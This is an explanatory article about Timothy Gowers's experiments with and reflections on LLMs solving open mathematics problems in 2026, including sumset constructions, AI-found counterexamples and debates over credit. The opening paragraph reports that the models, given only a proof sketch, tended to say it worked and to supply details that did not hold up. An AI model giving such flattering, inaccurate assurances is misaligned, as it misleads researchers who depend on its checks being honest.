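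GPT-5 Pro was also good at quickly showing him why an idea would fail. He wanted to build networks that had no large cliques (groups of points that are all linked to one another) but were hard to tell apart from random networks. In one attempt, each point stood for a set with an odd number of members, and he linked two points if their sets shared an even number of members. GPT-5 Pro replied that a simple calculation would distinguish this network from a random one. If its links are written as a table of 0s and 1s, the rows depend on one another far more than they would in a random network. The models did much less well on open-ended questions. When he offered only a sketch of a proof, they tended to tell him that it worked and to supply details that did not hold up when checked.

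Gowers compared the models to a knowledgeable research supervisor. He does not think he should be a joint author if he gives a PhD student a helpful suggestion on the spot because the idea comes more naturally to him than to the student, but he thinks he should be if he has struggled with the problem and found an idea that took more than standard expertise. No LLM had yet given him an idea like that. He did not think an LLM was likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem, by which he meant a problem that the standard tricks of its field cannot solve.

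This was close to what he had forecast in September. The models supplied standard knowledge very quickly, and he thought he would have found their proofs himself before long.

### The experiment with Nathanson's problems

Over the following months, LLMs solved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Gowers (2026) wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that one could laugh this off at first, because many of the solutions were already in the literature or followed easily from known results, but that "little by little the laughter has become quieter". By May 2026 he understood from other mathematicians that if a problem had an easy argument that people had overlooked, an LLM had a good chance of finding it. In September he had allowed for such cases as an exception.

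About a week before he published that post on 8 May, he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on some problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. He chose the paper because it contained many questions about relatively new quantities. Someone who poses that many questions cannot spend a week or two on each, so some are probably not very hard.

The problems concern sumsets. The sumset of a set A is the set of all sums of two members of A, including each member added to itself. If A has k members, its sumset has at least 2k − 1 members and at most k(k + 1)/2. For k = 4, these limits are 7, reached by {0, 1, 2, 3}, and 10, reached by {0, 1, 4, 6}. A set like {0, 1, 4, 6}, whose pairwise sums are all different apart from the order of the two numbers, is called a Sidon set. Nathanson had shown that every size between the two limits can be achieved using whole numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1, and he asked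 whether smaller numbers would do.

ChatGPT answered after 17 minutes and 5 seconds with a construction in which the largest number grows only like k². Gowers then asked for a write-up in the style of a preprint, which ChatGPT produced in 2 minutes and 23 seconds. He convinced himself that the argument was correct. The construction combines an evenly spaced set, which has few sums, with a Sidon set, which has many. Gowers thought that Nathanson's proof did essentially the same thing, but with powers of 2 as the Sidon set, whereas ChatGPT used a more compact one.

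With four members this makes little difference. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} also has 10 sums and spans 7, while {0, 1, 4, 6} spans 6. But the first ten powers of 2 span 511, from 1 to 512, while the shortest Sidon set with ten members spans 55. No construction can improve on k² by more than a constant factor. The sums of integers between 0 and N lie between 0 and 2N, so there are at most 2N + 1 of them. A Sidon set with k members has k(k + 1)/2 different sums, so N must be at least about k²/4.

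ChatGPT easily adapted the argument to sums of two different members. Gowers then asked about sums of h members, for any fixed h, but was much less hopeful. When h is greater than 2, some sizes between the smallest and the largest may be impossible. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked out exactly which sizes occur when k is large, but the numbers in his constructions grew exponentially with k. Gowers asked ChatGPT to find constructions whose numbers grew more slowly.

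| What Gowers asked for | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A better bound than Rajagopal's | 16 min 41 s | Exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2, instead of exponential in k |
| A write-up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | Rajagopal thought it looked correct |
| A polynomial bound, meaning one that grows like a fixed power of k | 13 min 33 s | An optimistic answer, with some technical statements left to check |
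| A check of those statements | 9 min 12 s | ChatGPT reported that it had checked them |
| A write-up as a preprint | 31 min 40 s | Rajagopal judged it almost certainly correct |

Rajagopal, who wrote a guest section for the post, called the improvement to k^α a routine modification of his own work. He was much more impressed by the polynomial bound. His constructions had used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. Sums of a few members are mostly different, but four copies of one member add up to the next. He could control how these coincidences affect the size of the sumset, and he used them to reach the sizes he wanted. The drawback is that the series grows exponentially.

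ChatGPT started from a set of much smaller numbers, u₁, u₂ and so on, chosen so that short sums never coincide. It then added 4u₁, 4u₂ and so on, so that four copies of u₁ add up to another member of the set. The new set has about half as many of these coincidences as a geometric series with the same number of members, which is enough, and its largest member is only polynomial in k. Rajagopal's version of the resulting bound is k^(10h³). For sums of three members (h = 3), this is k^270, while the numbers must grow at least as fast as k³, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

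Rajagopal wrote that he would be "very proud" to have had this idea after a week or two of thought, and ChatGPT had found and proved it in less than an hour. As far as he could tell, the idea was completely original, although its ingredients were already known. Methods for constructing sets like u₁, u₂ and so on go back to 1938, and the rest of the proof closely followed his own.

Gowers stressed that he had contributed no mathematics and had done nothing clever with the prompts. But Rajagopal recalled asking ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether any sets of small numbers behaved like his geometric series. If he remembered correctly, a person had identified what was missing, though Rajagopal had no idea whether such sets existed or how to begin constructing them.

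Gowers judged the result to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He considered it a non-trivial extension of Rajagopal's ideas, though not amazing, because it relied on them so heavily. He thought a PhD student would have needed quite a lot of time just to digest Rajagopal's paper. A human author could certainly have published the result, in his view, but sending it to a journal seemed pointless to him because nobody needed the credit. He suggested a separate repository for AI results that a mathematician or a proof assistant had checked.

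He concluded that to contribute to mathematics, one would now have to prove something that LLMs cannot prove. But he added that beginning researchers can use LLMs too, so their task is to prove something with an LLM's help that the LLM could not prove alone. He also noted that in his own recent collaborations, LLMs had made useful contributions but had not yet had "game-changing ideas". He did not know how far his conclusion applied outside combinatorics. Mathematicians in that field usually start from a question and reason back from it, while those in other areas may start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads. The second approach requires a sense of which observations are interesting, and he couldn't tell how good LLMs would be at that.

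The improvement on Nathanson's 2^k − 1 fits the September forecast fairly well. Using a more compact Sidon set is an easy idea once someone has redescribed Nathanson's proof, so this looks like one of the arguments that experts had missed. The polynomial bound is much harder to reconcile with the forecast, because Rajagopal had spent a summer on these constructions and did not find the step straightforward. Gowers described his change of mind as "a fairly large revision", although this was only one result, on a problem he had chosen because it might be easy.

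Gowers's forecast of a plateau was conditional on researchers pursuing current approaches, and OpenAI may have changed its methods between GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But the improvement did not come from the database of motivated proofs he had proposed as a remedy. The plateau had not appeared by August, by which time LLMs had solved a problem in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, that Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. The May experiment could not show whether the models were still guessing and checking, because even for the compact Sidon set, Gowers found it very hard to say how ChatGPT had arrived at the idea.

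## What does he think AI still lacks, and what would be left for mathematicians?

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 12 August, Gowers published a post trying to work out what LLMs are good at and what they still lack. He found the ten results extraordinarily impressive, but did not think LLMs had overtaken people at every part of mathematics. If they had, he argued, their speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results". He expected the post to date quickly and to be of interest mainly as a record of that month.

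### Why so many counterexamples?

LLMs had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding an example or a counterexample, rather than by proving that every object of some kind behaves in a certain way. Gowers named four:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than this allows.
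- **The Jacobian conjecture.** If a polynomial map passes a standard test for being reversible near every point (its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), the conjecture says that it has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is a map that passes the test but has no such inverse.
- **A non-sofic group.** A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. OpenAI constructed the first group that is not.
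- **Multicolour Ramsey numbers.** Suppose one colours every link between n points with one of k colours and avoids any triangle of a single colour. OpenAI showed that the largest possible n grows faster than exponentially in k.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that the unit distance result came in May, when the conjecture was 80 years old. According to *Fields Medal Winner Timothy Gowers Says AI Solved a Major Open Math Problem*, Gowers said AI had now solved "a major open problem" that many mathematicians had tried. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026), he wrote that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, and that people had done a wonderful job of explaining its proof. But nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and he thought nobody should.

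LLMs might seem especially good at statements of the form "there exists an x such that ...", and Gowers tested this idea on two older results. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Gluskin's 1981 result concerns normed spaces, in which every vector has a length. To compare two such spaces of dimension n, mathematicians look for the linear map between them that distorts lengths least. If that map stretches some vectors at most C times as much as others, the distance between the spaces is C. A theorem of Fritz John implies that the distance is never more than n, but the standard examples are only about √n apart. Gluskin chose spaces at random and showed that they are very probably n apart, up to a constant factor.

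Written out in full, the two results have the same logical pattern:

- There is a number N such that, for every odd n ≥ N, there are primes p, q and r with p + q + r = n.
- There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every n, there are n-dimensional spaces X and Y at a distance of at least cn.

Yet mathematicians would call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers attributed the difference to the role of n. Vinogradov's whole problem was to make three primes add up to a given n. Gluskin could easily find spaces of dimension n, and his only difficulty was getting them far apart.

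Mathematicians also have to find things to prove ordinary theorems. Someone using induction may have to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one case to the next. To prove that every object with property P has property Q, they may look for a property R that follows from P and implies Q. A special talent for existence statements would therefore help with theorems too, but the strongest theorems that LLMs had proved mostly fell short of the level of their strongest counterexamples.

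Whether a result counts as a "counterexample" depends on what people expected. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent form of the Ramsey problem, which asks how many triangle-free networks are needed to cover every link among n points. Splitting the points into two groups at each step takes 10 networks for 625 points, and splitting them into five groups takes 8. He had been trying to do much better, which turned out to be the right direction. To him, OpenAI had found an example of something he weakly expected, though it was a counterexample for those who had believed that no great improvement was possible.

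### A nose for promising directions

Gowers based his own explanation on two strengths that LLMs clearly have. They know a lot of mathematics, so they will probably find any fairly standard argument that solves a problem, and they work so fast that they can fail many times along the way. He guessed that they would do best on problems that require trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one gets lucky, and that people would do better, for now, on problems that require digging deeper and deeper. He found some support in the reactions of experts, who were often amazed by a solution but decided on closer inspection that the approach was not all that novel. This evidence is weak, because most proofs look easier once one has read them.

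Gowers imagined that LLMs would be very well suited to certain ways of looking for an example. One is to run through a stock of standard examples. In his textbook on functions with yes-or-no inputs, Ryan O'Donnell advises readers to test any conjecture on a handful of these, including majority vote and the "dictator" function, which copies a single input. Another way is to choose an object at random, as Gluskin did, and a third is to build one bit by bit to meet a long list of easy conditions.

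He thought three other methods depend more on judging whether one is making progress. The first is to treat the object being sought as a metavariable and collect the conditions it must satisfy. The second is to try to prove that no such object exists, and learn from where the attempt gets stuck. The third is to start with a guess that will probably fail, work out what is wrong with it and correct it.

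Gowers called this kind of judgement "nose". A mathematician with a good nose can tell when an approach is making progress, and so prune the search tree heavily. He expected people to keep an advantage longest on problems with deep search trees that have many branches at each point, because even a computer could not search such a tree without pruning.

His evidence came from working with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. When he discussed an open problem with it, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also often reported that it had failed to answer his question but had reduced it to a much narrower one, which sounded very promising, he wrote, "until it has happened five times" without obvious progress. He described these as impressions and gave no count of successes and failures. In July, however, Gowers had reported that the model had twice solved,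 from a single prompt, a problem that he liked very much and had thought hard about. He found this strange and not particularly pleasant, though he was quite pleased to see the problems solved.

Gowers gave two reasons why further training might not give LLMs a nose for mathematics. First, they learn mostly from tidied-up proofs that hide how people found them, which is also why he wanted a database of motivated proofs. Second, mathematicians also see little of one another's thinking, but they learn by doing research. This difference is smaller than it looks, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts.

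The other reason is that a system with so much knowledge and speed has less need to rule out unpromising paths. It could do well for a long time with methods that would be far too inefficient for a person, then get stuck on problems where the number of possible paths grows too quickly. Gowers suggested penalizing a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking an answer from the literature.

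He did not think any of this would stop LLMs permanently. He thought training alone might give them a nose as good as ours within a year or two, and that they would probably overcome the obstacle "quite soon".

### The cap-set test

It would be hard to know when an LLM had cleared that bar, because an idea that looks original may come from a paper in its training data. One could give weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, a carefully designed set of problems and see which problems they solve. Gowers also said he would be convinced by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

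The cap-set problem concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different, as in the card game Set. The question is how many lists one can choose without including a line. Before 2016, the best upper bound on this number, as a proportion of all lists, shrank only a little faster than 1/n. The 2016 bound shrinks by about 8% each time n goes up by one, which is far faster when n is large.

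Gowers was surprised by how far the result surpassed the earlier bounds and by its method, which was utterly unlike anything he had thought of trying. Mathematicians then rushed to learn what else the technique could do. He wanted an LLM to produce methods like this, which are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight, and are hard to find by accident. He admitted he could not say precisely what would count.

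### The theorems of autumn 2026

De Toffoli and Duede report that within two months, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open questions. After that, one could no longer cite a shortage of results as evidence that LLMs still lagged behind people.

At first, the most famous results were still examples. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*), which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, OpenAI's result was a blow-up with forcing, an example in which an external force acts on the fluid and the solution breaks down after a finite time.

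The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, fits the pattern less well because the theorem concerns the difficulty of whole classes of problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But proving hardness involves constructing a way to translate other problems into the one in question, so finding an object is a large part of the work here too. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. Gowers had described a very different reaction in August, with experts tending to decide that the approach was not so novel after all.

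The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem in the ordinary sense. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had already reduced this bound to 3/8, as Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

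According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) that Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long argued for checking proofs by computer, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

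In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI is not limited to famous problems that happen to be easier for it. It was reasonable to suspect such a limit after earlier results, but people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for.

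It is much harder to tell whether finding the proof required a nose for promising approaches. Nobody yet knows whether its ideas will come to seem natural, and mathematicians cannot adopt a new technique from a proof they do not understand. A formal proof spells out steps that people omit, and even a very long one could come from a search with few wrong turns, so the proof's enormous length does not show that Claude searched wastefully.

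The result on the exponent of matrix multiplication combines an example, a faster method, with a theorem that no method can do better. Andreas Maier explains it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The method multiplies two large n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, whereas many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI published the method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The theorem followed in November.

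Gowers published his August and 17 September posts before any of these three proofs came out. Other experts cannot apply the cap-set test for him, because it depends on how much a proof surprises him.

### Training, credit and the reason to struggle

Gowers had begun to write about the consequences for people in May, after ChatGPT improved on Nathanson's results. Supervisors could once help PhD students get started by suggesting fairly gentle open problems, and papers like Nathanson's were a good source of these. If LLMs can solve gentle problems, Gowers wrote, "that is no longer an option". Someone starting a PhD that autumn would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that by then mathematical research would have changed "out of all recognition".

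He also told people considering research that they might not be able to attach their names to theorems for much longer. He asked readers to imagine someone solving a major problem in a long exchange with an LLM, where the person gives useful guidance but the LLM has the main ideas and does all the technical work. Gowers did not think we would regard this as a major achievement by the person. In July he added that the loss might matter less than mathematicians fear, since most stars have no names and people might get used to unnamed theorems too.

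He still saw great value in struggling with a hard problem. He did not think the satisfaction alone justified several years of someone's life, but people who solve hard problems learn things about problem-solving that they cannot learn from reading solutions. He expected them to be better at solving problems with AI, just as good programmers get more out of AI coding tools and people who understand arithmetic are quicker to notice when a calculator's answer looks wrong. This advantage depends on AI still needing a skilled user. In July, Gowers said he expected AI to surpass people at every aspect of mathematics eventually. He thought this might happen within two or three years, but did not rule out people doing interesting work with AI for quite a bit longer.

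Gowers also considered how to run the separate repository he had suggested for AI-made results. He preferred to have a proof assistant, rather than a mathematician, check the results, and thought moderators might also require each result to answer a question from a human-written paper. He did not want moderation to create vast amounts of work. By July, checking had become easier. He had used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to turn a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know any Lean.

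### Two declarations he did not sign

In his July post, Gowers responded to the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that came out of a workshop he had attended in Leiden, the Netherlands, in September 2025. More than 3,000 people had signed the declaration by the time he wrote. He agreed with most of it but was uncertain about several of its confident claims.

One of these was its recommendation that credit should continue to belong to humans, which he found hard to apply to the unit distance result. Another was that nobody should train AI on mathematicians' work without their consent. Gowers replied that almost all new papers are freely available online before a journal publishes them. He added that mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers, so anyone who objects to a machine doing so needs a further reason.

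Gowers's main worry was the loss of mathematical culture. He imagined a pandemic that killed all mathematicians but no one else. Their papers would survive, but reviving the tradition of understanding them would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer felt it was worth spending years becoming experts. To prevent this, he wanted mathematicians to care less about who owns a result. If one person gets an LLM to solve an important problem from a single prompt, and another works through the solution and explains it to others, the second should get "the lion's share of the credit". But he doubted that the role of explaining would last either, since a future ChatGPT might write an ideal textbook for each reader.

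The letter from 25 Fields medallists appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, which had set off a dispute. Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a related result with Alpöge about fluids without friction, and had made what Guillen calls serious allegations of misconduct by OpenAI. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the letter as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that it had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September.

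The medallists argued that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals. Companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians use them to measure how well they understand a subject. In the past, solving such a problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complained that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. They wrote that ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. They feared that an accelerating supply of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground. They also thought that AI could improve mathematical understanding, but that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control it.

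Gowers agreed with much of this, including that mathematics faces a crisis. To support the medallists' point about learning, he described trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that they went up by 6 each time. This never led him to a proof, but he later understood these sequences much better because he had discovered them himself.

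Perhaps his main reason for not signing was the letter's statement that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", a quarter of a century earlier, he had written that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand mathematics, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided.

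His objection applies to only part of the letter's case. Failing to credit earlier work is unfair whether mathematicians care more about solving problems or about understanding, and those who love solving problems have the most to lose if AI solves them first. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected more of the letter's case. He wrote that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret an AI system's work, as already happens with some human proofs. After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede argued the opposite, that a proof has to be something people can share and understand.

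Gowers's views on credit were already close to those of at least one signatory, Tao. In a public lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", meaning explaining proofs, checking them and finding better versions.
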